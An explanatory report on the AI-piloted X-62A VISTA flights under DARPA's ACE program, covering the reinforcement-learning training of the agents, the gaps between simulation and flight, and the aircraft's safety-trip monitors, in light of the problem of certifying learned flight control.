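# The AI-piloted flights of the X-62A VISTA and what they show about certifying learned flight control

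## The program, the aircraft and the flights

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses as a research aircraft. In December 2022, trained software took over from the pilots and flew it through combat manoeuvres against simulated opponents. In September 2023, trained software also flew it in mock dogfights against an ordinary F-16 flown by a human. Both sets of flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military.

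In this field, an agent is the trained software that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres. Several developers supplied agents to ACE and trained them largely by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent picks an action and the simulator returns the new situation and a reward or penalty. Over many rounds, the agent learns a rule, called a policy, that matches situations to actions and earns a high total reward, so nobody writes the rule by hand.

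Airworthiness is the fitness of an aircraft, in a particular configuration, to fly safely within stated limits. Certification is a formal finding that a design meets set safety requirements for its intended use. An authority can let an experimental aircraft fly over a test range, with a trained crew and tight limits, without certifying its design for service.

### Why DARPA chose dogfighting

DARPA launched ACE in May 2019. In the launch announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), DARPA said it expected close-range air combat to be rare in future wars and wanted pilots to command several uncrewed aircraft at once. A pilot can do that only if software handles the second-by-second flying and the pilot trusts it enough to look away. According to the program's page, DARPA's *ACE*, a human may choose the strategy, targets and weapons, while the autonomous system works out the details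 of manoeuvre.

DARPA wanted software to earn trust through dogfighting, as new fighter pilots do. Air forces teach them dogfighting soon after take-off, navigation and landing, and instructors and squadron mates use it to judge whether a pilot is any good. Dogfighting also suited the purpose for engineering reasons. It has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do, although the behaviour inside those limits is highly nonlinear.

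Dogfighting is also dangerous. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters in April 2024 that the F-16 and F/A-18 communities had suffered dozens of midair collisions over the previous few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The automation already in service on fighters handled simpler tasks, such as pulling an F-16 away from the ground when the pilot failed to react.

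ACE tried to measure how much pilots trusted the software. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses. Researchers hoped to tell from these recordings whether a pilot was relying on the software or watching it nervously. The program's stated aim was to calibrate trust as well as increase it. Calibration matters because a pilot can have more or less confidence in the software than the evidence of its safety justifies.

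### The aircraft and the participants

The Air Force has only one VISTA. It first flew in April 1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*, and was originally meant to imitate other aircraft. Its VISTA Simulation System (VSS) is a set of computers that can replace the normal F-16 control laws, so that the jet responds to the stick as another design would. The Test Pilot School used the jet to show students what an unstable or unpredictable aircraft feels like, at relatively little risk. The Air Force renamed it the X-62A in June 2021 and finished a large upgrade in 2022.

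That upgrade allowed agents to control the aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023), the engineering firm Calspan provided an updated VSS. Lockheed Martin provided a Model Following Algorithm, which makes the jet match the motion of a simulated aircraft, and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), through which autonomous software sends its commands. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, explained in a DARPA video that agents send commands into VISTA as though they were commanding the simulated model. For the ACE flights, that model was a standard F-16, so the X-62A, itself a heavily modified F-16, behaved much like the aircraft in which the agents had trained.

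The Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, manages the X-62A. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation for the early competition, judged the entries and later flew its own agent. Three companies, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI, supplied the other agents in the first flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) took part with a separate program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, which dealt with combat beyond visual range.

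A team from the Air Force's partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined in 2022 and, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), had an agent ready for live flight within six months. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, writes that ACE cost tens of millions of dollars and required years of specialised software and hardware work and the labour of hundreds of experts.

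### Five wins in a simulator

Before the main program began, DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition to find out whether agents could learn to dogfight. Eight teams entered, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm. Their agents competed in several rounds from late 2019 onward, first against agents that APL had written and then against one another. In the final on 20 August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4.

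Heron's agent then fought a human pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with the call sign Banger, who flew using a virtual reality headset. The agent won all five engagements, which began from neutral positions at different altitudes. It won mostly with fast, very accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first met. In the fifth fight, Banger survived those early passes by manoeuvring hard out of the agent's plane of motion, but lost a little later.

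In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said that the agent had beaten the pilot consistently "in this limited environment". DeMay and colleagues, who ran the event, list perfect state information among its unrealistic features, meaning that the agent knew exactly where its opponent was and how it was moving. Defense News reported that the developers had not yet trained the winning agents to respect the safety guidelines that pilots must follow in training, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The 5–0 score is good evidence that reinforcement learning could produce a formidable player of that simulation, but it comes from five bouts against one pilot and does not show how such an agent would behave in a real aircraft, where a collision is possible.

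### The step that ACE skipped

The original plan, described in DARPA (2020), had three phases: simulation, then small uncrewed aircraft, then a full-size combat aircraft in 2023. Aerospace Testing International reported that the small aircraft were to fly late in 2021 and that the full-size aircraft was then planned to be an L-39 jet trainer (*AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*).

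ACE dropped both parts of that plan and went straight to the upgraded VISTA when it became available. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over as program manager, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that skipping the small aircraft had saved a year or more. The agents therefore moved from a simulator to a full-size fighter with people on board, without first flying a cheaper, uncrewed aircraft. DARPA could accept that because VISTA already had ways to take control back from experimental software.

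### From December 2022 to September 2023

The first campaign ran from 1 to 16 December 2022 and comprised 12 flights. ACE shared them with a separate AFRL program, so not all 12 were dogfighting tests. According to AFRL, its own agents fought one-on-one engagements beyond visual range against a simulated adversary, while the ACE agents practised close-range manoeuvring against simulated opponents. Engineers could swap one program's agent for the other's in minutes, and on several occasions pilots completed tests for both within hours. Lockheed Martin reported that agents controlled the aircraft for more than 17 hours in total.

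Hefron reported no major problems in these flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he regarded as normal for a first move from virtual to live flight. Finding such differences is the reason for testing on a real aircraft, since an agent trained in a simulator learns to fly the simulated aircraft, including the simulation's errors.

A second round of flights followed in April 2023. Engineers changed the software throughout the campaign, almost daily by one account. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the official total as more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed across 21 test flights. The program promoted this pace as a strength, but it also means that the 21 flights did not all test the same version of the software.

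In September 2023, VISTA flew for two weeks against a real F-16 with a human pilot. In some of the set-ups, VISTA began at a disadvantage. The agents flew defensively at first, then offensively, and finally in nose-to-nose passes. Two pilots aboard VISTA monitored its systems and switched between agents. Officials said the pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at what officials described as "1,200 miles per hour". That figure is more likely the jets' head-on closing speed than the speed of either one, although Defense News gave it as the speed of the aircraft and Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote "Mach 2".

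Published accounts also disagree about whether the total of 21 flights includes the dogfights. Defense News placed all 21 between December 2022 and September 2023, which seems to include them. Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting on the same briefing, placed 21 flights before the dogfights began. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* spread the 21 across three test windows in the same ten months. Those windows were probably December, April and September, which would put the September flights in the total, but the official announcement does not break the number down by month.

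DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights in April 2024, seven months after they took place, but did not say who won. Hefron cited classification as the reason. He also said the purpose was to show that the team could safely test AI agents in a setting where mistakes could kill, and that winning was not the goal.

Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, later told The War Zone that his company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements. He did not specify how many of those engagements, if any, took place in a real aircraft against a human. Without the September scores, the public cannot compare the agents' performance in the air with their performance in simulation.

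### The secretary's flight and what followed

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A's front seat for about an hour on 2 May 2024. Behind him sat a safety pilot, whose job was to disconnect the software and fly the aircraft if anything went wrong. Hatch and Kozaitis (2024), writing for the Air Force in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, reported that neither touched the controls during the test flight. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, described speeds above 550 miles per hour, forces of five times gravity and passes within 1,000 feet of a second F-16 flown by a human pilot. The Air Force account mentions only a "simulated threat", which is consistent with a real F-16 playing the enemy.

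After landing, Kendall said he would trust the still-learning software to decide whether to launch weapons, though he added that humans would always oversee their use. His willingness to fly publicly showed his confidence in the software, but the flight added only one more planned series of test points to the evidence about it.

Copp also reported that VISTA had made only about two dozen similar flights since its first dogfight. Added to the earlier 21, that makes roughly 45 ACE flights by May 2024, or fewer if the two counts overlap. Copp wrote that some agents were already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat, but again gave no scores.

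In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was controlling a jet other than VISTA, an F-16 from the standard fleet, in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had converted the F-16 under a program named VENOM. VISTA is also still flying. In *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, D'Urso (2026) reported that agents made 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor mounted on the jet.

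When the Air Force and DARPA made the dogfights public in 2024, Valpiani acknowledged that there was no civil or military route for certifying agents of this kind to control an aircraft. The Air Force had already let them fly a fighter, on and off, for 16 months, with two people on board and, in the dogfights, another in the opposing jet.

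## The learned agents: how they were trained and what they controlled

An agent of this kind is built around a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a description of the situation into a command. Training sets those numbers, so a reviewer cannot check the behaviour by reading the code. "Understandability and verification are holding us back," Valpiani said in a DARPA video that The War Zone reported on. How much that matters for safety depends on what the network was trained on and how much of the flying it does.

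### Learning by simulated combat

At each step of the trial and error, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing both aircraft, and outputs an action, such as a stick and throttle setting. Each step covers a fraction of a second of flight. A training algorithm uses the record of many steps to adjust the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

Training this way takes an enormous number of engagements, so the simulator has to be fast. APL's simulator ran much faster than real time. Shield AI later ran millions of simulated dogfights a day, according to an engineer in the company's case study *Autonomy for the World*.

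An agent that always fights the same opponent learns to beat that opponent and little else, so APL used self-play. DeMay and colleagues describe a training system that stored frozen earlier versions of the agent for the newest version to fight. Once the newest version won often enough, the system added a frozen copy of it to the store and continued training. The system gave every version an Elo rating, as in chess, and picked stronger opponents more often. Shield AI describes a similar approach, in which its best agents face increasingly capable adversaries in a league.

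If a simulator rewards an agent only for hitting its opponent, an untrained agent has almost nothing to learn from because it almost never hits anything. Developers can add smaller rewards for useful intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping, but DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. They preferred a curriculum, in which the agent masters an easy version of the task before moving on to harder ones.

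### A worked example from 2020

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed public account of a dogfighting agent from this line of work. It describes how Lockheed Martin built PHANG-MAN, its entry in the trials. PHANG-MAN came second to Heron's agent and, like Heron's, won 5–0 against a graduate of the F-16 weapons course.

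PHANG-MAN received noise-free data on its own aircraft, including position, speed, attitude and fuel state, and on the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health. It set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, or 15,000 steps.

An aircraft scored by holding its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second depended on the distance d in feet:

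damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

An aircraft that held its opponent in the cone did one unit of damage per second from 500 feet away and half a unit per second from 1,750 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, either from damage or from dropping below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

Because that score was so hard to earn at first, Pope and colleagues shaped the reward, and they did so differently for three separate networks:

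- The Control Zone policy earned most for sitting behind the opponent with its nose on target, where the opponent could do little to shake it off.
- The Aggressive Shooter attacked from any side, including head-on, and earned more for close shots.
- The Conservative Shooter earned the same for a shot at any distance within range, so it tended to keep a firing position even when each second scored little.

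For the two shooters, the reward at each step was the sum of four terms. The agent gained reward for having the opponent in its gun cone and lost reward for being in the opponent's. It also received a penalty of (θ/180)^(4/9) for pointing away from the opponent, where θ is the angle in degrees between its nose and the other aircraft. The exponent makes the penalty large even for small errors. At 10 degrees off, the penalty is about 0.28, compared with 0.06 if it were proportional to the angle.

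The fourth term penalized flying too low. It was close to zero at 1,500 feet, −2 at 1,300 feet and almost −4 at the 1,000-foot limit. Because the penalty began above the limit, the agent learned to stay clear of it.

None of the reward terms directly penalised collisions. The Control Zone policy lost reward for getting too close from behind, at around 800 feet, but this was to stop it overshooting and losing its advantage. The shooter policies had no such term, though they were the ones that attacked head-on. The design was sensible for the contest, where aircraft lost health only from gunfire and low flying, but it would have given an agent no reason to keep its distance from a real F-16.

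A fourth network, the selector, chose ten times a second which of the three policies should fly. The team trained the three policies first, then froze them and trained the selector on top. All four networks used a method called soft actor-critic, which maximises the expected sum over time of

r + αH

where r is the reward at each step, H is the entropy of the policy (a measure of how random its choices are) and α sets how much that randomness counts. The entropy term pays the agent to keep trying different actions while it learns, so it is less likely to settle early on a mediocre habit.

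PHANG-MAN first trained against simple scripted opponents. Once it was winning more often than it lost, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN and imitations of rival teams' agents. The agent eventually had thirty opponents, besides self-play, and the system scheduled more fights against those it did poorly against. The individual policies took up to a month to train and the selector up to a week.

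The version that Lockheed Martin entered in the final had won 191 of 300 test fights against three opponents and lost 57; the rest were undecided. Two of those opponents were its own shooter policies flying alone, and it lost to them regularly even though it could beat an expert human five times in a row. Results also varied with the starting positions and the opponent, so a different set of fights may give such an agent a quite different win rate.

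The team found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different models of graphics processor. The differences were around one part in a million, but they accumulated because the agent acted fifty times a second, and they sometimes turned a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues suspected rounding in the hardware, and dealt with it by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. The finding matters for certification because testing a network on one computer is weak evidence of how it will fly on another, unless engineers have checked that their outputs match.

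### What changed before the agents flew

PHANG-MAN, a 2020 predecessor of the agents that flew, did not fly in ACE. DARPA did not list Lockheed Martin among the suppliers of agents for December 2022, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) confirms that none of the company's AI systems had directly controlled VISTA before a later project, flown in 2025. The agents that flew did not all share the same internal design. According to Search, the Air Force–MIT team used a liquid time-constant network, whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on their input.

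Developers had to test each agent in stages before it reached the aircraft. Shield AI describes three stages. Engineers tested the agent first in detailed simulation, then with real aircraft hardware on the ground, and finally in supervised flight. The ground stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, can expose delays, interface faults and the kind of numerical mismatch that Lockheed Martin's team had met. Search describes much the same build-up for ACE as a whole, and says it took months of planning across dozens of organisations.

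Before an agent could fly live, Shield AI also required it to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began with an advantage, and to die in fewer than 10% of those it began at a disadvantage. Other measures covered how smoothly it controlled the aircraft, how accurately it fired and what the company calls "G-loading efficiency". G-loading is the force that manoeuvring puts on the airframe and crew, so engineers were evidently tracking how hard the agent manoeuvred. Shield AI does not describe a training penalty for exceeding the aircraft's structural limits.

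The two headline thresholds measure fighting skill. A "death" is a simulated shoot-down, so an agent could meet both thresholds while flying dangerously close to its opponent. Shield AI says only that it aimed for "near-zero" violations of safety criteria such as minimum altitude and separation. An approving authority would want a figure, the number of simulated hours it was based on, and the range of situations those hours covered.

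The various developers' agents all connected to the X-62A through the same software, the ACE Distributed Operations Manager (ADOM), which Johns Hopkins APL wrote. Mike Avera, APL's technical lead for the program, said the agents can't fly the jet without it. ADOM included simulated weapons, so that a shot could count without anyone firing. It also held the training rules that pilots follow in practice combat, and communication links that let the pilots and the ground team see what was happening.

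This arrangement let engineers replace one company's agent with another's without rebuilding the connection to the aircraft, and check agents from different developers against the same rules. A reviewer would also have to examine ADOM, since an error there could affect every agent.

### The gap between simulation and flight

Hefron was still describing gaps between simulated and live results in April 2024, 16 months after the first flights, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Officials have not published measurements of these gaps, such as how far the aircraft strayed from its predicted path.

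According to Shield AI, pilots in early test flights found that the agent closed too aggressively when moving in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added this rule as a constraint in training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately at later test events.

The simulated aerodynamics were probably not at fault, though Shield AI presents this as a case of simulation failing to match reality. A reward for hitting the opponent encourages an agent to close quickly, so this one may have done just what its training favoured. The pilots wanted something the reward had left out, and a more accurate flight model would not have fixed that. Fixing it required people who knew what a gun approach should feel like, and real flights in which they could notice that this one was wrong.

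The teams could make such fixes quickly. Valpiani told reporters that the team could load new software while VISTA was waiting to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which also flew its own agents in the December 2022 flights, said its team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. It credited the aircraft's system of automatic disengagements with letting the team do this "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues".

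The count of more than 100,000 changed lines of code is a poor measure of how heavily the agents were reworked. A neural network's behaviour depends on its trained weights, and engineers can replace all of them without changing any code. According to APL, the changes between flights involved much besides the agents, including test points, network constraints, control laws and other software aboard the X-62A. The total therefore indicates how fast the whole system was changing, but little about how differently the agents flew from week to week.

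Retraining also has less predictable effects than an ordinary software repair. A programmer who corrects one rule in a conventional autopilot can usually say which situations the correction affects. When engineers retrain a network to approach more slowly, they adjust numbers that also shape its behaviour elsewhere, and they can only find out whether something else has changed by testing it further.

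### Stick and throttle

In ACE, the agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, according to Search. Like a human pilot in an F-16, they did not move the control surfaces directly.

The F-16's designers gave the aircraft relaxed stability, which makes it more agile but means it will not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance. A computerised flight control system keeps it flyable by making constant corrections. When the pilot moves the stick to request a manoeuvre, the system calculates how to deflect the control surfaces. According to Search, an agent given direct control of those surfaces would probably fail.

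PHANG-MAN worked in the same way. Its outputs were named after control surfaces, but they went into the simulated F-16's flight control system, which determined how the surfaces moved. On VISTA, the commands passed through SACS to the model of an F-16, and conventional software moved the real surfaces so that the jet followed the model.

The interface can also take other kinds of commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes separate VISTA flights with a human pilot, in which SACS turned a desired load factor (how many g the aircraft pulls) and a desired roll rate into commands for the actuators. These flights illustrate what the conventional layer does, but they are not evidence of what the ACE agents sent.

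The learned part of the system chose the manoeuvres, many times a second, while software written by engineers kept the aircraft stable. This makes the safety problem smaller, because a reviewer does not have to show that a neural network can balance an unstable jet. A substantial problem remains, because the network's stick commands can still fly a stable aircraft into the ground or another aircraft.

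### How new the flights were

The announcements' claims to novelty differ in scope. Lockheed Martin called the December 2022 flights "the first time AI engaged on a tactical aircraft". The U.S. Air Force, announcing the dogfights, said that traditional autonomy had flown for decades but that machine learning had been "historically prohibited" because of its high risk and the lack of independent control.

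Software that learned or adapted had influenced the controls of fighter-type aircraft long before ACE, so both claims go too far if taken literally. In 1996 VISTA flew with a "self-designing controller", which estimated in flight how the aircraft was responding and recalculated its own control law accordingly. NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks in its flight control system in 1999, and in the 2000s tested networks that continued to adjust during flight.

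In those projects, a human pilot decided where to go, and the learning software was an adaptive controller that helped the aircraft respond properly, for instance after damage or a failed control surface. In ACE, the learned software chose where to go and conventional control laws flew the aircraft accordingly. Automated combat manoeuvring also had precedents. Search mentions Death Claw, an automatic gun-run system for the F-16 that had some success against ground targets but was never practical against aircraft. It used classical control methods, in which engineers write down how the system should correct its errors.

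ACE's claim to novelty is narrower but still considerable. Its agents appear to have been the first trained by reinforcement learning to choose a full-size fighter's manoeuvres in close combat, at first against simulated opponents and then against a real one. For certification, the older projects show that adaptive flight control has a long research history, but they offer less help with ACE's particular difficulty of showing that a learned choice of manoeuvre will be safe.

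### How the agents located the opponent

The ACE agents did not have to keep sight of the other aircraft, which takes much of a human pilot's effort in a dogfight. In effect, the human-flown F-16 kept sending them its position and movement. According to Search, the agent received all the data it needed from the adversary, whereas an operational aircraft would have to rely on its sensors. Hefron told reporters that the plan had always been for a data link to pass state information between the two jets, as reported in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*.

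A later official account is hard to reconcile with the use of a data link. *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Chase Kohler, the chief spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, said human operators had locked onto the targets in VISTA's 2024 dogfights while the AI flew the plane. He may have meant different flights, or a step in which the crew selected the target whose data the agent then received. For the September 2023 fights, the data link is the better-supported explanation because it comes from the program manager and agrees with what an Air Force test pilot wrote. The agent did not have to find its opponent in either account.

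This greatly simplified the task. Search estimates that a description of the adversary may need fewer than 100 values, while real sensors can deliver megabits of data every second for a computer to interpret. Radar can also be ambiguous about range and speed, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that stands out too little against the sky. An agent trained only on clean data may respond badly when its opponent seems to vanish or jump. The ACE flights could not test for that, so their safety record covers only manoeuvring with good information about the other aircraft.

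### Later tests on VISTA

Pope and colleagues listed imperfect information and randomised simulations among the improvements needed before full-scale flight. Lockheed Martin and the Test Pilot School used randomisation in HAVE REMY, a 2025 project in which agents tried to evade missiles. They aimed to vary the simulated conditions so widely that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range the agent had already encountered.

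Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and moved the best through increasingly detailed simulators. At least five flew the aircraft, on about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025, according to participants who spoke to Aerospace America. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took it back when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

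Lockheed Martin counted more than 100 test points and reported "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. The participants agreed that the agents had transferred successfully to the real aircraft, but neither account includes a measurement of how closely the flights matched the predictions. The company also tested monitoring software meant to assess that match during flight, and the results could be useful evidence for a reviewer if they are published.

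Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but some did not. First Lieutenant James Wang, who flew in the front seat, recalled an agent turning left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The jet swung round the outside of the turn and into a dive, and the negative g lifted the crew out of their seats. This may have been a good way to avoid the missile. But a safety pilot has to judge within moments whether a manoeuvre is clever or a mistake, and that is harder when no pilot would fly it.

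The missile in HAVE REMY was simulated, so the aircraft's sensors had nothing to detect. In the HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026, VISTA carried a real sensor, Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which tracks aircraft by their infrared emissions. The agent used the pod's live data to fly the 27 intercepts. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the target was a real T-38 jet trainer and contrasts the tests with earlier ones that relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs.

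HAVE HEAT removed part of the limitation in ACE by letting the agent steer by what the aircraft itself detected. However, an intercept is an easier tracking problem than a dogfight because the target usually stays ahead. In a turning fight, the target may pass overhead or end up behind the aircraft, where a forward-looking pod cannot follow it. The published accounts leave out how many intercepts the agent attempted and how often the pod lost its target. Those numbers would be better evidence of reliability than the count of 27.

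HAVE HOLIDAYS, a parallel test program on VISTA that month, dealt with the equipment around the agent. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that engineers installed an outside developer's autonomous agent, added new hardware to process sensor data, and tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous software within limits set by its users. The Test Pilot School was still working on restraints for the agents more than three years after the first of them flew.

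## Safety trips: how the aircraft disconnects experimental software

The X-62A can disconnect experimental software automatically, a capability it had more than two decades before it flew AI agents. Engineers call this a safety trip. Monitors on the aircraft check quantities such as airspeed and g-load. When one of these comes too close to its limit, the aircraft disengages the software and control passes to the safety pilot. The monitors check the aircraft's motion and the health of its systems, so they work the same way whether the commands come from a neural network, a conventional control law or a student pilot.

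### From the agent to the control surfaces

Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023) describes a sequence in which the crew connects the agent last. The safety pilot, in the rear seat, first flies the X-62A to the right altitude and speed on the normal F-16 controls. The person in front loads a model of the aircraft that VISTA will imitate, and the pilot engages the simulation. The person in front then loads an agent into SACS from a tablet, and someone presses a button to start autonomous flight.

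From then on, each command passes through several layers:

1. The agent sends its command through APL's ADOM software.
2. SACS passes the command to the simulated F-16 and sends the agent's side of the system up-to-date information about the aircraft's state. Its hardware includes a mission computer known as the "Einstein Box", according to Airforce Technology.
3. The VSS works out how the X-62A must move its control surfaces and set its engine to match the simulated F-16.
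4. The digital flight control computer, which belongs to the F-16 itself, passes the commands on to the actuators that move the surfaces.

The disconnect comes near the end of the control chain. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a briefing on the aircraft as it was then, places the automatic monitors and the pilot's disconnect around the flight control computer, which also holds the ordinary F-16 control laws. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the same arrangement as a selector between the experimental software's commands and the safety pilot's. The selector passes on the software's commands until a monitor detects a violation or the pilot asks for control.

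A fault in the agent, ADOM, SACS or the simulated F-16 can reach the control surfaces only through the VSS. Disengaging the VSS therefore disconnects all four at once, without anyone having to identify the faulty software in flight.

Chris Cotting, the Test Pilot School's director of research, told Breaking Defense that the VSS and SACS are "completely independent of the flight control system on VISTA". Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) explains that the VSS runs alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it. The independence has limits, because both systems command the same actuators and the VSS reaches them through a connection to the flight control computer. A badly designed connection could in principle disturb the ordinary controls. The Air Force therefore flew the upgraded aircraft in autumn 2022, before any agent was aboard, to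 check that the F-16's flight control system still worked as expected with the new VSS and SACS attached. The team tested how well the VSS could imitate other aircraft only after that check.

### What happens in a trip

According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, the safety trip disengages the experimental control system when the aircraft approaches a monitored limit. The trip then stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot, who flies it on the normal F-16 controls.

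Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told the publication that the experience can be "disconcerting" because "things still look like they're going bad initially". Disconnecting the agent stops its commands, but a jet that was rolling quickly or pitching up keeps some of that motion until the control surfaces have moved and the air has acted on them. Stabilising the aircraft also doesn't necessarily put it on a safe course. A jet can be stable in a steady dive, and the pilot still has to pull out.

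The safety pilot can also disconnect the software by hand, without waiting for a monitor. Kohler reports that no pilot had to do so in the September 2023 dogfights, but the automatic monitors may still have tripped. A reviewer could learn more about how close the agents came to the limits from a count of trips with the cause of each.

### What the monitors check

The Air Current reports that the system monitors over 200 limits, and that the Air Force proved it in the late 1990s and left it unchanged in the 2022 upgrade. *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Kivioja, Larson and colleagues, 1996) describes VISTA's first research project, flown in September 1995, when an early form of the system had over 100 automatic trips. Engineers may have added more in the next few years, or the two counts may group the limits differently.

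According to Kivioja and colleagues, the trips guarded against excessive loads on the aircraft, failures of sensors or computers, and "structural excitation", which means commands that set the airframe vibrating. The trips therefore covered faults in the test equipment as well as dangerous flying. Hobbs and colleagues list the kinds of variable that such a system may monitor:

- the positions of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and how fast they are moving;
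- the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the sideslip, which is how far the aircraft is flying sideways;
- the g-force along the pilot's spine and from side to side;
- airspeed, roll angle, roll rate and yaw.

Monitoring how fast the control surfaces move is especially relevant to learned software. An agent may reverse its commands many times a second because doing so worked in simulation, and the real actuators may not keep up. The monitor can catch this before the aircraft reaches an extreme angle or load.

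The most specific public figures for the limits come from Thurling and Landers. In 2001, the VSS could stay engaged between +6.8 g and −2.44 g (negative g pushes the crew up against their straps) and up to an angle of attack of 16 degrees, which they called a slightly smaller range than that of the basic F-16. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the VSS keeps experiments inside a smaller envelope to leave the safety pilot room to recover. The 5 g that Copp reported for Kendall's 2024 flight is well within the 2001 limits, but those may no longer have applied, because engineers had replaced the VSS by then and a test team can also set tighter limits for a particular flight.

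The monitors have to keep working when other components fail. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) describes a "quad-redundant" VISTA Integrity Monitor that backs up the safety pilot. It has four parallel channels, so one faulty channel need not disable the protection. This redundancy helps against broken hardware, but not if all four channels apply the same badly chosen limit.

The monitors' long service is evidence in their favour. Weingarten (2004), in *Flight and Aerospace Research*, records 334 VISTA flights between 1999 and 2001 alone. Engineers replaced the original VSS computers during the same contract, and the computers were replaced again in the 2022 upgrade. The Air Force could therefore test untried agents with a protective system its crews had used for years. That experience came mostly from human pilots flying simulated aircraft, however, and Weingarten does not report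 how often the monitors tripped or whether they ever failed to.

Tight limits also interrupt testing. In the 1995 project, researchers proposed 18 simulated aircraft configurations and dropped six, either because they triggered safety trips in flight or because VISTA could not match them well enough. An agent that flies close to a limit can trigger trips too, and each trip ends the test point before all its data is collected. To reduce interruptions, engineers have to keep the agent further from the limits or move the limits closer to the point where flight actually becomes unsafe.

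Hobbs and colleagues suggest training the agent to avoid safety trips by ending a simulated episode whenever it crosses a trip limit. The agent then earns no more reward from that episode, which gives it an incentive to stay inside the limits. This should reduce the number of trips, but the monitors would still provide the protection in flight.

### Disconnection, recovery and correction

Run-time assurance is the general name for a separate system that checks a controller during operation and intervenes before it does something unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues divide it into three kinds:

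| Kind | Intervention near a limit | Return to the original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Small changes to the controller's commands | As soon as its commands are safe again |
| Switching | A pre-planned safety manoeuvre in place of its commands | When the manoeuvre has removed the danger |
| Latched | Control by a backup for a longer period | Only when specified conditions are met |

The paper classes VISTA's trips as "switching", although its own definition of "latched" fits better, because the agent does not resume as soon as the aircraft is back inside its limits. The safety pilot flies until the crew chooses to engage the software again. The backup is also unusual because it is a person, supported by the F-16's normal control laws, whereas a switching system would fly a manoeuvre that engineers had designed in advance.

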